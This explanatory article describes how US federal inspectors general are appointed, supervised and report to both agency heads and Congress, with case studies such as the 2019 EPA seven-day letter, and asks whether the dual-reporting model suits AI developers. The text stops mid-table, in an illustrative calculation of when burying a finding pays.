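# Inspectors general and dual reporting: how the US model of independent internal oversight works, and whether it suits AI developers

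## What is an inspector general, and what does dual reporting mean?

An inspector general (IG) heads an office that audits and investigates a US federal agency from inside that agency. The agency provides the IG's office space and gives the IG's staff access to its records, and its head has some say over the IG. The IG does not run any of the agency's programmes. Most of these offices operate under the Inspector General Act of 1978 (the IG Act), now part of title 5 of the US Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 federal IGs whose posts were created by statute, as of July 2026.

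Dual reporting means that an IG must report to both Congress and the agency head, which is the secretary, administrator or board that runs the agency. The agency head can order a fix straight away. Congress can't run the agency, but it can hold hearings, change the law or withhold money if the agency head does nothing. An AI developer could in principle copy this design by having its own auditors report to an outside body as well as to its board. Whether it should depends a good deal on how the arrangement works in government.

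### Why Congress created the offices

Before IGs existed, some agencies had internal units that looked for waste and fraud. The State Department got an early version of an IG in 1959 and the Department of Agriculture in 1962, but the model that Congress later spread across the government came from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). In the 1970s, congressional investigators found widespread inefficiency and mismanagement in HEW's programmes, and found that the audit and investigative units that should have caught these problems were weak.

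In January 1976 the House Committee on Government Operations recommended that the Secretary of HEW put those units under one official, who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programmes. Congress created such an office by law the same year. It established an IG for the new Department of Energy in 1977 and IGs for 12 agencies through the IG Act of 1978. *Statutory Offices of Inspector General* (Kaiser 2003) describes consolidating auditing and investigations as the basic function of these offices.

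According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate committee that handled the 1978 bill saw an inherent conflict of interest wherever auditors work under the person whose programmes they audit, and it believed the IG model removed that conflict. The model does remove it for most of the agency, because a bureau chief has no authority over the IG who audits the bureau. But the secretary is ultimately responsible for every programme in the department, and the IG still reports to the secretary. The conflict therefore remains at the top of the agency, where the IG's second reporting line, to Congress, has to counter it.

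Congress has substantially amended the Act four times:

- The 1988 amendments extended the model to smaller bodies, mostly boards and commissions, and required outside reviewers to check each IG office's audit work.
- The 2008 amendments created a council of IGs, known as CIGIE, and required advance notice to Congress before the removal of an IG.
- The 2016 amendments strengthened IGs' access to agency records and made it easier for them to compare data across different agencies' computer systems.
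- The 2022 amendments tightened the rules on removing IGs and on filling their posts temporarily.

### Who appoints an IG, and who can remove one

The Act creates two kinds of IG. The President, with the Senate's consent, appoints the IGs of 33 Cabinet departments and larger agencies, which the Act calls "establishments". Agency heads appoint the IGs of 30 smaller bodies, the "designated federal entities", such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Peace Corps. Another seven IGs operate under their own statutes. The President appoints two of them, who oversee intelligence agencies, and agency heads appoint the other five, who are in the legislative branch. In total, the President appoints 35 of the 70 IGs and agency heads appoint the rest.

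Under the Act, whoever appoints an inspector general must disregard political affiliation and choose solely on integrity and demonstrated ability in a field such as accounting, auditing, law or investigations.

Whoever appoints an IG can usually remove them. The President can remove presidentially appointed IGs, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* observes that the IG Act does not appear to restrict the reasons. But the President must give both houses of Congress the reasons in writing at least 30 days beforehand. The Congressional Research Service (2024) places this procedure between removal without limits and removal "for cause", which is allowed only on stated grounds such as neglect of duty.

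An IG appointed by an agency head is harder to remove when the head is a board or commission than when it is one person. Section 415 of title 5 of the U.S. Code allows a board or commission to remove its IG only with the written agreement of two-thirds of its members. On a five-member commission that means four votes, so a chair with a bare majority of three cannot remove the IG. Where one person is the head, as at the Peace Corps or the National Archives, that person can both appoint and remove the IG, subject to the same 30-day notice to Congress.

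The Postal Service has the strictest removal rule, and its IG is the only one of the 70 with for-cause protection. Under section 202 of title 39 of the U.S. Code, the IG serves a seven-year term and can be removed early only for cause, with the written agreement of at least seven of the Postal Service's Governors and three members of the Postal Regulatory Commission, a separate agency. The law provides for nine Governors, so if three seats are vacant, nobody can remove the IG, even for cause.

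Gary Kepplinger, then general counsel of the Government Accountability Office (GAO, Congress's own audit agency), suggested that an IG is more independent the further the appointing official is from the body under audit, which favours presidential appointment. Others reply that presidential appointment can politicise the post. The Postal Service complicates Kepplinger's ranking, because people inside the postal system choose its IG, yet that IG has far more protection from removal than the IG of any Cabinet department. A legislature can therefore protect an IG from removal without requiring an outside appointment, and vice versa.

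### Supervision without a veto

The agency head supervises the IG but has no general power to stop the IG's work. This arrangement, the legal core of the model, is set out in two adjoining sentences in section 403 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. The first places each IG under the "general supervision" of only the agency head or, if the head delegates the task, the next officer down. The second forbids both officers to stop the IG from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena during one.

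There are exceptions, chiefly to protect secrets. The U.S. Code lets the Secretary of the Treasury halt some of that department's IG audits and investigations when they involve certain sensitive information. The Secretary of Defense has a similar power over the IGs of four intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, if vital national security interests require it. Congress still learns when these powers are used. The Secretary of Defense, for example, must explain the decision to the armed services and intelligence committees within seven days.

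Other provisions make it harder for the agency to withhold resources from the office or reward it. IGs hire their own staff. Under later parts of section 403 in the U.S. Code, they take legal advice from a counsel who reports to them or to another IG, and they may not accept cash bonuses.

An IG also has a right of timely access to all records available to the agency that relate to its programmes. Under section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, this right overrides other laws unless Congress has passed a provision that expressly names the IG and limits the access. Grand jury material has its own procedure. The IG can subpoena documents held elsewhere, such as by a contractor, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

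These powers have two gaps. First, the subpoena clause covers documents, data and physical things, but does not mention compelling a witness to testify. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (2018), in *IG Subpoena Authority Act*, endorsed a bill to add that power. Second, an IG cannot subpoena a federal agency, including the IG's own. If officials unreasonably refuse to hand over records, section 406 requires the IG to report the refusal to the agency head without delay, which works well when a subordinate is withholding the records but badly when the agency head is responsible.

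The largest limit on IGs is that the agency decides whether to follow their recommendations. A 1994 law gives the agency head six months to decide on each recommendation in an IG's audit report, and the agency must complete whatever action the head chooses within 12 months of the report. If it misses that deadline, the IG must list the matter in every semiannual report to Congress until the agency finishes. The provision contains no other penalty.

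The U.S. Code requires an IG who has reasonable grounds to suspect a federal crime to report it to the Attorney General, and many IG offices employ agents who can make arrests. An IG's agent can therefore arrest a contractor for defrauding a programme, but the IG cannot make the agency close the loophole the contractor used. Someone else has to act on that finding, so it matters a great deal who receives it.

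### Audits, inspections and investigations

IG offices produce three main kinds of review. The IG at the Department of Veterans Affairs used all three to examine how long veterans waited for medical care, and the Congressional Research Service compares the cases.

An audit examines how a programme works, usually across many sites. In March 2017 the IG published an audit of waiting times and access to care at medical facilities across one of the department's regional networks. Audits must meet GAO's government auditing standards, which require more evidence and documentation than the standards for inspections.

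An inspection, which some offices call an evaluation, addresses similar questions about a narrower subject, such as one facility or one aspect of a programme. In the same month the IG reported on scheduling, staffing and quality of care at the department's health system in Anchorage, Alaska. CIGIE writes the standards for inspections.

An investigation concerns what particular people did. In October 2016, for example, the IG reported on allegations that employees at a medical centre in Salisbury, North Carolina, had manipulated waiting times to meet scheduling goals. An investigation can lead directly to prosecution, dismissal or a ban on government contracts. Audits and inspections normally end in recommendations to the agency, so the IG's inability to compel the agency to act matters most there.

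### The corporate counterpart

Many large companies have an internal audit team, which resembles an IG's office. The team checks whether the company's controls and risk management work, and it is independent of the managers it checks. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, writes the standards for internal audit.

Internal audit usually has two reporting lines. The head of the team reports *functionally* to the board of directors, which approves the team's charter and work plan, hears its findings, and has the main say over who leads it. The same person reports *administratively* to management, often to the chief executive, on everyday matters such as expenses, office space and personnel procedures. This split lets management handle routine administration without deciding what the auditor may examine.

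Internal auditors use "dual reporting" to mean something different from an IG's dual reporting. *Standards Update Mapping new to old*, which compares two editions of the profession's standards, reproduces a 2017 passage under which the chief auditor needs direct and unrestricted access to senior management and the board, and can get it through a "dual-reporting relationship". Senior management and the board are both inside the company, whereas an IG reports to Congress, which is outside the agency, as well as to the agency's head.

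The newer standards, in force since January 2025, still give the board a central role. Internal audit gets its mandate from the board or, in some parts of the public sector, from applicable law, according to the IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024). In the IIA's *What New Internal Audit Standards Mean to the Board* (2024), an adviser to the standard-setters explains that the board or senior management must provide the conditions internal audit needs. So the people who run or govern the company also guarantee the auditor's independence.

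Suppose a company's auditors find a serious fault that the chief executive wants to keep quiet. They can report it to the board through their functional line, but if the board also prefers silence, neither reporting line lets them take it further. Directors who hold no other job at the company may be more willing to act, but they still have duties to the company. An IG whose agency head wants to bury a finding has a legal duty to keep Congress informed.

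One organisation can have both systems. Amtrak, the national passenger railway company, has a board of directors and also an IG under the 1978 Act. Under the U.S. Code, if Amtrak goes a full fiscal year without a federal subsidy, it drops off the list of covered bodies when the next year begins. Congress thus tied Amtrak's outside reporting line to public money. A company that takes no such money has no equivalent line unless another law or a contract creates one.

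## How does a finding get from an inspector general to Congress?

Most findings can reach Congress without passing through the agency head. When an IG recommends that the agency fix something, section 404 of title 5 of the U.S. Code requires the IG to send the document containing the recommendation to the head and to the congressional committees that oversee the agency. The IG must also post it online within three days of giving the head the final version. The head can dispute the recommendation but cannot withhold it.

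The agency head has a larger role in two other channels. The IG sends the head a semiannual report on its work and, when it finds a serious or flagrant problem, a "seven-day letter". The head must pass both to Congress. Complaints from intelligence whistleblowers follow a similar path under a separate procedure.

### The semiannual report

The reporting periods end on 31 March and 30 September. The IG must give the report to the agency head by 30 April or 31 October, and the head then has 30 days to send it to the committees. The head may attach comments but, as the Congressional Research Service explains, may not alter the report. The head must also make copies available to the public on request within 60 days of sending the report to Congress, although most offices post it on their websites.

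This timetable makes the report too slow for urgent warnings. If an IG discovers a fault on 1 October, the report covering it is due to the agency head by 30 April. The head then has until 30 May to send it to Congress, almost eight months after the discovery.

The semiannual report's strength is its completeness. Under the 2022 amendments, which the U.S. Code prints as a note to section 405, the IG must describe significant problems and list each unfinished recommendation from earlier periods with its potential savings. The IG must also list every audit, inspection and evaluation from the current period, and describe every investigation that confirmed misconduct by a senior official.

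The report must also describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the IG's independence, such as a budget cut meant to weaken the office or a long delay in handing over records. It must describe any retaliation against a whistleblower and what the agency did to the official responsible. Until 2022, the IG also had to report important management decisions with which the IG disagreed. Congress dropped that requirement, but an IG may still include matters that are not on the required list.

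The agency head has to send the congressional committees a second report alongside the IG's. In it, the head states how much misspent money the agency recovered or wrote off and explains why the agency has not finished acting on older audits.

IGs seem to value their semiannual reports, though many would like to write them less often. In a survey for GAO's *Inspectors General* (1999), 35 of 56 IGs wanted to report annually instead, and only one wanted to abolish the report.

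### The seven-day letter

Section 405 of the U.S. Code also provides a faster channel. An IG who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" in the agency's programmes or operations must report them to the agency head immediately. The head must send the report to the appropriate committees within seven calendar days and may attach comments. Here too, according to the Congressional Research Service, the head may not change the IG's text.

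The section does not define "particularly serious or flagrant", so the IG judges what qualifies. It also sets no penalty for an agency head who misses the deadline.

IGs seldom use the letter. GAO cites a survey by a council of IGs, last updated in 1989, which found that seven IGs had used it on ten occasions. GAO's own survey found no letters between January 1990 and April 1998. GAO's *Inspectors General* (2011) reports that only one of the 62 IGs surveyed had used the letter. Federal News Network's *Issa seeks closer relationship between IGs, Congress* (2012) gives the survey period as three years from fiscal year 2008. GAO's survey of the 62 IGs appears to be the latest government-wide count.

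### The Environmental Protection Agency letter of 2019

In October 2019 Charles Sheehan, the acting IG of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), sent a seven-day letter about Ryan Jackson, chief of staff to the agency's head, Andrew Wheeler. Jackson had refused to cooperate with two inquiries.

One was an audit that three members of Congress had requested. In May 2017 Deborah Swackhamer, who chaired an EPA scientific advisory board, testified before a House committee. Jackson had obtained her testimony before the hearing and contacted her about it, and the members suspected that he had tried to interfere. Sheehan (2019) reports in *Despite Requirements of Inspector General Act, Chief of Staff Refuses to Provide* that when auditors asked Jackson on 3 October 2019 who had given him the testimony, he refused to say. The auditors asked him to confirm his refusal by email, then asked his supervisor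 to order him to answer. Jackson eventually wrote back that he would not "point fingers".

The other inquiry was an investigation into a personnel matter. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Seven Day Letter* (2019), Jackson walked out of an interview with the IG's agents in July 2019. He then refused a second interview unless they told him its subject in advance. Sheehan maintained that employees could not set conditions for interviews.

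Sheehan first used the letter as a warning. On 24 October he emailed Wheeler a full draft and gave Jackson until the end of 28 October to cooperate. Jackson did not, so Sheehan sent the final letter on 29 October. Wheeler then had until 5 November to forward it to five congressional committees.

EPA officials asked Sheehan to withdraw the letter, and he refused, according to the Washington Examiner's *EPA fights agency watchdog accusations chief of staff stonewalled investigations*. Wheeler forwarded it on the last permitted day. In his comments, he called Sheehan's refusal "troubling" and said it undermined a cooperative relationship. The agency's response also included its general counsel's opinion that Jackson did not have to identify his source.

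In a letter of 13 December, committee chairs told Wheeler that they had first learned of the dispute from the seven-day letter and that the EPA had still not corrected the problem (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2019).

Five days later Jackson sat for the interview. He explained, "I just wanted it to be over with" (Bogardus, 2020, *Clash with IG over chief of staff cools down*). The agents told him the general nature of the investigation but did not show him their questions or let the EPA's lawyers attend. Sheehan told Congress that the agents needed nothing more from Jackson.

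The audit went worse. Jackson never told the auditors who had given him the testimony, and the EPA stood by its legal opinion.

The draft letter achieved nothing. Jackson gave an interview 50 days after the final letter, but the auditors' question remained unanswered. The final letter probably helped to produce the interview, because Jackson resumed contact with the IG's office after Sheehan sent it. The chairs' intervention may have added pressure, but Jackson and the office had already spent a month negotiating conditions.

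### Why an unsent letter can matter

An IG can use a seven-day letter as a threat because agency heads would usually rather fix a problem quietly than explain it to several committees. The IG also has a reason to wait, because the threat loses most of its force once the letter is sent. If the agency head gives way, the IG sends no letter. But letters would be just as rare if IGs were too timid to write them or disagreed with Congress about what was "flagrant", so their rarity alone is weak evidence that the threat works.

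In GAO's 1999 survey, 12 of the 22 presidentially appointed IGs who gave an opinion found the seven-day letter useful to a great or very great extent. For IGs appointed by agency heads, GAO reported 20 of 24 in its text, but the percentages in its chart imply about 15. Three IGs wrote that threatening to send a letter gets immediate results. Another had twice threatened to send one, and the agency complied both times.

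These answers came from the IGs who make the threats. GAO did not verify them and, because the survey was anonymous, could not ask for details. IGs also supplied the explanation in GAO's 2011 report that agencies usually resolve problems before a letter becomes necessary. The threat probably works on some agency heads some of the time, but it failed at the EPA.

Even when a threat succeeds, Congress may not learn about the problem. Darrell Issa, then chairman of the House Oversight Committee, complained in 2012 that IGs used the letter to pressure agencies without informing lawmakers. His complaint arose from an $800,000 conference that the General Services Administration held in Las Vegas, according to Federal News Network. The agency's IG had been investigating for almost a year before Congress heard about it.

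The statute supports Issa's objection. Section 405 requires an IG to report a flagrant problem immediately and does not provide for bargaining first. But an IG who obtains the missing records within a week has arguably served Congress better than one who sends it a letter and waits. The practice is hardest to defend when the agency fixes the immediate problem and the committees never learn how serious it was.

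### Testimony, briefings and members' requests

An IG need not wait for a formal report to tell Congress about a finding. The Act, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, gives IGs a continuing duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed". They do this partly by testifying at hearings and briefing committee staff. They also write to committees directly, as Sheehan did in January 2020 to report how the Jackson dispute had ended. Issa wanted IGs to use this general duty more, so that Congress would hear of problems that never led to a seven-day letter.

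The law allows such contact. Under section 405 of the U.S. Code, nothing in the IG Act authorises anyone to withhold information from Congress, apart from certain tax information. But the section requires an IG's office to get a whistleblower's consent before giving Congress anything that would identify them.

Many other findings reach Congress through published reports. Most IGs must post each audit, inspection or evaluation report on their websites within three days of submitting the final version to the agency head. According to the Congressional Research Service, a shared website, oversight.gov, opened in October 2017 and holds most IG reports issued since 2014. A committee can search it for recommendations that agencies have not carried out.

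Members of Congress can also ask an IG to examine an issue, as three of them did in the Swackhamer case. An IG may decline all or part of such a request. The EPA's IG accepted only two of the three questions in the Swackhamer request and passed the third to the agency's ethics lawyers. But an IG must carry out any review that a statute orders. Sheehan said in 2019 that statutes required his office to do about 13 audits a year.

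This open system does not suit intelligence agencies well. According to the Congressional Research Service, the laws governing the IGs of the Central Intelligence Agency and of the Intelligence Community as a whole do not expressly require them to publish individual audits. Much of their work would be too secret to publish anyway. Their findings therefore depend more heavily on the private routes to Congress.

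### The "urgent concern" procedure

An intelligence employee who discovers wrongdoing may be unable to describe it without revealing classified information. Congress created a lawful route for such complaints in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, and a later law added a parallel one through the IG of the Intelligence Community. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, and not a disagreement over policy.

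The Intelligence Community's version works as follows:

1. The employee gives the complaint to the IG.
2. The IG has 14 calendar days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the IG sends it to the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the intelligence agencies.
3. The DNI has seven calendar days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
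4. If the IG does not find the complaint credible, the employee may still take it to the committees, but must first notify the DNI through the IG and follow the DNI's directions on handling it securely.

A credible complaint should thus reach Congress within 21 days, but one made in 2019 did not. In it, a whistleblower alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the Intelligence Community's IG until Trump removed him in 2020, judged the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI.

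Maguire did not forward it within seven days. Justice Department lawyers had advised that the complaint did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern, because it concerned the President's conduct, not an intelligence activity under the DNI's authority. Atkinson disagreed. He could not forward the complaint himself, but he told the intelligence committees that it existed and that Maguire had not forwarded it. The committees demanded it, and Maguire released it later in September, after the dispute became public.

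The lawyers' reading of the definition was at least arguable, but the problem is that the DNI acted on it. The statute gives the IG 14 days to assess a complaint and describes the DNI's next step as a duty to forward it, yet the DNI treated the IG's conclusion as open to review. If a DNI can do that, the seven-day deadline for forwarding applies only when the DNI agrees with the IG.

In *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) later accused Atkinson of relying on second-hand information and biased witnesses. ODNI is not a neutral judge of a dispute about its own conduct. Even if its criticism is right, Maguire could have made the same points in his comments and forwarded the complaint on time.

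### The complaint about Director Gabbard

A complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, who was DNI when the case became public, took far longer. A whistleblower filed it in May 2025. The Associated Press reported that it accused her of withholding access to classified information for political reasons, and that this allegation did not appear credible to the IG who first reviewed it.

The IG made the complaint available to the "Gang of Eight", the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence, on 2 February 2026. That same day, the whistleblower's attorney accused Gabbard of withholding it for eight months while claiming that it needed legal review (Klepper, 2026, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*). Gabbard denied wrongdoing and said she had turned it over at the proper time (Straight Arrow News, *Secret complaint and disputed timeline drive concerns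 about DNI Tulsi Gabbard*).

The procedure partly supports her account. The seven-day deadline applies to complaints that the IG finds credible, and the first reviewer had not found this allegation credible. The whistleblower could still go to Congress, but only after receiving security directions from the DNI. This step was one cause of the delay, according to a letter to Gabbard published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026). According to the same letter, Gabbard had told the IG that her acting general counsel never informed her that she still had to provide these directions.

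The material was also unusually secret. According to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, current IG Christopher Fox told the intelligence committees that the underlying intelligence report was the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent concern complaint. He added that officials would ordinarily brief the Gang of Eight on such a report only orally. Secrecy could explain careful handling and perhaps some weeks of delay, but it is a weak explanation for a delay of eight months.

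The whistleblower had to wait for instructions from the DNI, Gabbard, before taking a complaint about her to Congress. These events do not establish that she delayed the complaint on purpose.

### Reports that pass through the person they concern

The design of these channels makes them least reliable when a complaint concerns the official who has to pass it on, or that official's superior, which is when Congress most needs an independent report. At the EPA, the head forwarded a letter about his chief of staff on the last permitted day. In 2019, the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about the President he served. In the Gabbard case, the person accused controlled a necessary step.

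The agency head doesn't need to forward a seven-day letter to Congress. The IG could send it to the head and the committees on the same day, as IGs already do with recommendations, and the head's comments could follow within the week. That would still involve the head, who can order a fix, may know facts that the IG has missed, and should have a chance to answer before Congress reacts. An AI developer that copied the present rule would have the same flaw, because it would rely on its chief executive to forward the auditors' most serious findings to an outside body.

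Classified complaints are harder to handle because someone has to decide who may see them and how to deliver them safely. Congress could give that task to the IG or to a security officer whom the complaint is not about.

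## Whom does an inspector general serve when the agency head and Congress disagree?

By law, an IG serves both the agency head and Congress. Sherman Funk, a former State Department IG, compared the job to "straddling a barbed wire fence" (Government Executive, 2007). The two duties are reasonably compatible when the head also wants to fix the problem, but they conflict when the head wants to keep something from Congress or when members of Congress want to use an audit against the head.

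### The Justice Department's objection

In February 1977 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on the law, reviewed a bill to create IGs in 11 agencies. OLC concluded in *Inspector General Legislation* (1977) that the bill was unconstitutional. It said an IG would be "neither fish nor fowl", working under the agency head's supervision yet reporting directly to Congress.

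OLC's main argument was about the separation of powers. The President controls the executive branch, which in OLC's view includes control over what its officials tell Congress. The bill would have made IGs send Congress reports that nobody else had cleared, and hand over any document Congress requested. Congress could then have used an IG to get papers that the President might otherwise withhold under executive privilege, the claimed right to keep some information confidential.

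OLC also thought that Congress had no right to supervise agencies continuously, though it admitted that many existing laws had similar reporting requirements. It proposed that agency heads send the reports and control their contents. That would have ended the IG's divided loyalty, but Congress would have read only what the agency head approved.

### What Congress conceded

In *Inspector General Access to Information* (2015), Paul Light, a scholar of government at New York University, writes that every department the bill would cover sent witnesses against it. The only executive-branch witness in favour was Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department already had an IG. He testified that the IG had caused no significant problems and that he kept asking the IG to do more.

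Congress gave OLC some of what it wanted:

| Issue | The 1977 bill | What OLC wanted | The 1978 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the IG | General supervision by the agency head | Supervision by the head and ultimate control by the President | General supervision, but the head generally cannot stop an audit |
| Regular reports | Straight to Congress, without clearance | From the head, who controls the contents | Through the head, who may comment but not alter them |
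| Documents Congress requests | The IG must supply them | Executive privilege preserved | No such duty |
| Removal of an IG | The President must give Congress reasons | No such duty | The President must give Congress reasons |

According to Light, the Senate committee made the third concession, dropping the duty to supply documents, because officials feared that IGs would become a "conduit" for sensitive papers. In 1989 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the Act did not oblige IGs to give Congress confidential details of open criminal investigations. An IG must therefore keep Congress informed but need not hand over every document in its files.

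The second concession probably explains why seven-day letters pass through the agency head. Congress wanted the IG's own words, but the Justice Department wanted the agency head to control them.

Passing a law does not refute a constitutional objection to it, and OLC later made the same argument about other agencies. It objected in *Constitutionality of Statute Requiring Executive Agency to Report Directly to Congress* to a law requiring the Federal Aviation Administrator to send budget information to Congress and to his superiors at the same time.

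The practical objection has a better answer in a 1978 congressional report, quoted by Light, which observed that managers do not always report failings in their own programmes. It said an IG's responsibilities should therefore "run directly to the agency head and ultimately to Congress". On this view, the two duties conflict mainly when a head wants to withhold information from Congress, and Congress created IGs partly for that situation.

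IGs tend to stress how much they help the agency. John Helgerson, then IG of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said in 2007 that IGs were there "to help the agency do its job better", as Government Executive reported. Light writes in *Authorities and Expectations for Inspectors General* (2006) that most IG recommendations need action by the agency, not new laws, so an IG needs a working relationship with the agency head. But this also gives the IG a reason to be lenient with the head.

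### How agencies withheld records

Sometimes the pressure from an agency is crude. In 1995 a senior Transportation Department official called the department's IG, Mary Schiavo, about her audit of a Boston tunnel project and told her to "knock it off". She told him to reconsider, and a few hours later he called back and told her to forget the conversation.

Withholding records is quieter and harder to resist. In August 2014, 47 federal Inspectors General (2014) complained to Congress that agencies had restricted three of their colleagues' access to records. The signatories made up most of the 73 IGs then in government, by the count in Fox News' *Serious limitations govt watchdogs unite in letter slamming Obama administration transparency*. In all three cases, agency lawyers had decided that other legal rules overrode the IG Act's promise of access to "all records":

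- The Peace Corps refused its IG full access to records of sexual assaults on volunteers. Its general counsel relied on a 2011 law that had also given the IG the job of examining how the agency handled such assaults.
- The Chemical Safety Board, a small agency that the EPA's IG also oversees, claimed attorney-client privilege. The IG sent a seven-day letter in September 2013, and a House committee held a hearing nine months later.
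- Parts of the Justice Department withheld records from three reviews. The department's leaders eventually released them, on the ground that the reviews would help the leaders themselves.

The Justice Department's reason affects whom an IG serves. If the department gives the IG records because a review helps the Attorney General, it may withhold them when the review would embarrass the Attorney General.

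OLC gave that reasoning a formal basis in July 2015 in *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information*, an opinion on wiretaps, grand jury material and some consumer credit records held by the FBI. OLC concluded that the department could usually share them with the IG, for example when the IG's review would help the department's leaders supervise law enforcement. But it also concluded that the secrecy laws forbade sharing wiretap and grand jury material for a review that had little or no connection with that supervision. OLC reasoned that the words "all records" did not override those laws because a general clause does not normally override a specific one unless Congress clearly intends it to.

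Michael Horowitz (2015), the department's IG, told the Senate that this reading seriously threatened the independence of every IG. Two department officials, Perkins and Uriarte (2015), replied that Congress had limited disclosure of the records because they were exceptionally sensitive. Light sided with Horowitz and argued that Congress had expected IGs to receive secrets and guard them.

Light's argument is stronger as policy than as a reading of the law. One 1978 passage he quotes calls access "crucial" but makes it subject to other statutes, such as the Privacy Act. The Office of Legal Counsel's interpretation was defensible, but it left inspectors general dependent on the people they were reviewing.

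Congress settled the matter by changing the law. It had already put a clause on access into the department's 2015 budget, but OLC found that the clause did not override the secrecy laws. Congress tried again in the next budget, and in *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) OLC accepted that the department had to share the records for the rest of that fiscal year. The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 then established that an IG's right of access overrides most other laws, though an IG generally still needs the Attorney General's approval to see grand jury material.

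Reporting to Congress as well as the agency head did help here, because only Congress could rewrite the law. But it was slow. The dispute lasted at least five years, since OLC had received its first request for an opinion on the subject by 2011.

### When an agency head can halt an audit

Several officials besides the Secretaries of the Treasury and Defense can halt an IG's work to protect secrets. GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) also lists the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Attorney General, the chair of the Federal Reserve, the Postal Service's Governors and the Director of the CIA. The Secretary of Energy now has a similar power.

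At the Justice Department, the Attorney General can block an audit to protect information such as open investigations, undercover operations and the identities of confidential sources. The Attorney General must give the IG written reasons, and the IG must send them to Congress within 30 days. This process is better than the one for seven-day letters because the official who blocked the audit does not control whether Congress hears about it.

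IG offices told GAO that, as of May 2009, an agency head had used the power only once. In January 1998 the Attorney General ordered the Justice Department's IG to delay a report on alleged links between the CIA, Nicaraguan rebels and crack cocaine, because the report contained information about an open drug investigation. The IG told Congress the same day. The Attorney General lifted the order in July, after the investigation ended, and the IG published the report unchanged eight days later.

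Agency heads must explain to Congress if they formally halt an audit, but not if their lawyers find a reason to refuse records. All three agencies in the 2014 letter refused records this way, so the single use of the formal power in several decades may not reflect restraint.

Congress has since widened the formal power. Under the U.S. Code (2013), the Attorney General could stop the Justice Department's IG from carrying out audits and investigations or issuing subpoenas. The current U.S. Code also lets the Attorney General stop the IG from "accessing information" that is protected. Light had argued in 2015 that a power to halt an audit did not include a power to withhold records, but the law now plainly grants both. This is a real loss for IGs, although Congress at least learns when an Attorney General uses the power.

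### How members of Congress can shape an audit

Members of Congress influence IGs mainly by asking for audits. In 2013 such requests drew J. Russell George, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), into a partisan fight. His office audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which conservative groups had accused of handling their applications for tax-exempt status unfairly.

TIGTA began the audit because members of Congress had raised concerns, according to the report reproduced in Tax Notes' *TIGTA Releases Report on IRS Mishandling of EO Applications of Conservative Groups* (2013). TIGTA (2013) told Congress that its auditors had reviewed more than 600 applications. The auditors found that the IRS had used inappropriate criteria to select groups for extra scrutiny, delayed their applications and asked them unnecessary questions.

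The IRS confirmed the main findings. Four days before the report came out, Lois Lerner, the official in charge of tax-exempt organisations, said that staff had selected cases because their names included terms such as "Tea Party" or "Patriots". TIGTA (2013) quoted her remarks in later testimony.

The dispute was over what the audit left out. TIGTA's spokeswoman said Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, had asked for a narrow inquiry into Tea Party groups. Republicans admitted contacting TIGTA but denied limiting the audit, according to The Hill's *House Republicans deny asking Treasury IG to limit IRS audit*. They pointed out that only a broader inquiry could establish whether the IRS treated conservatives worse than others. George later testified that his spokeswoman "misspoke". House Oversight Committee Democrats (2014) published that exchange alongside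 a complaint about private meetings with members of one party.

In February 2014 two Democratic lawmakers asked the Integrity Committee, which handles allegations against IGs, to review George's conduct (Government Executive's *Two Democrats File Complaint Against Watchdog for Handling of IRS Probe*, 2014). The committee investigated, and in a 2019 letter published by Tax Notes the lawmakers were still asking George for an unredacted copy of his response to the committee. Thomas Davis, a Republican and former chair of the House Oversight Committee, had called George a "straight shooter" in The Washington Times in 2013.

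None of this proves that Issa set the audit's limits. The Republicans' explanation makes sense, but the spokeswoman's statement is awkward for them and for George. Even an accurate audit can mislead if it examines how an agency treated one side and leaves readers to guess about the other. TIGTA later published a separate audit of the selection criteria that the IRS had used from August 2004 to June 2013 (described in Steptoe's *TIGTA Releases Report on Criteria for Tax-Exempt Applications Review*), but it would have been more useful at the start.

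Congress may also distort an IG's priorities without asking for anything. A critic interviewed for Government Executive's *Agency watchdogs need to be watched, critics say* (2003) argued that IGs have an incentive to label people as wasteful because they report waste totals to Congress twice a year.

### An illustration: when does burying a finding pay?

Suppose an agency head gains *G* by burying a finding. Congress learns of it anyway with probability *p*, and the head then suffers a penalty *C*, such as a damaging hearing or a lost job. The head can expect to benefit from burying the finding only if *G* is greater than *p* × *C*.

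Suppose an agency head gains 10 (*G*) by burying a finding but loses 40 (*C*) if it comes out. Burying it is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure (*p*) is below 25%. If that chance is 80%, the head gains 10 but has an expected loss of 32, so releasing the finding is better.

Now suppose that Congress can learn of the finding only from the IG, who may be dismissed for reporting it. An IG who is dismissed suffers a loss of 20. IGs differ in how much they value informing Congress, and that value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. An IG reports the finding only if that value exceeds the expected loss, which is the probability of dismissal times 20.

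| IG's risk of dismissal | IG's expected loss | Chance that Congress learns (*p*) | Head's expected cost (*p* × *C*) | Does burying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
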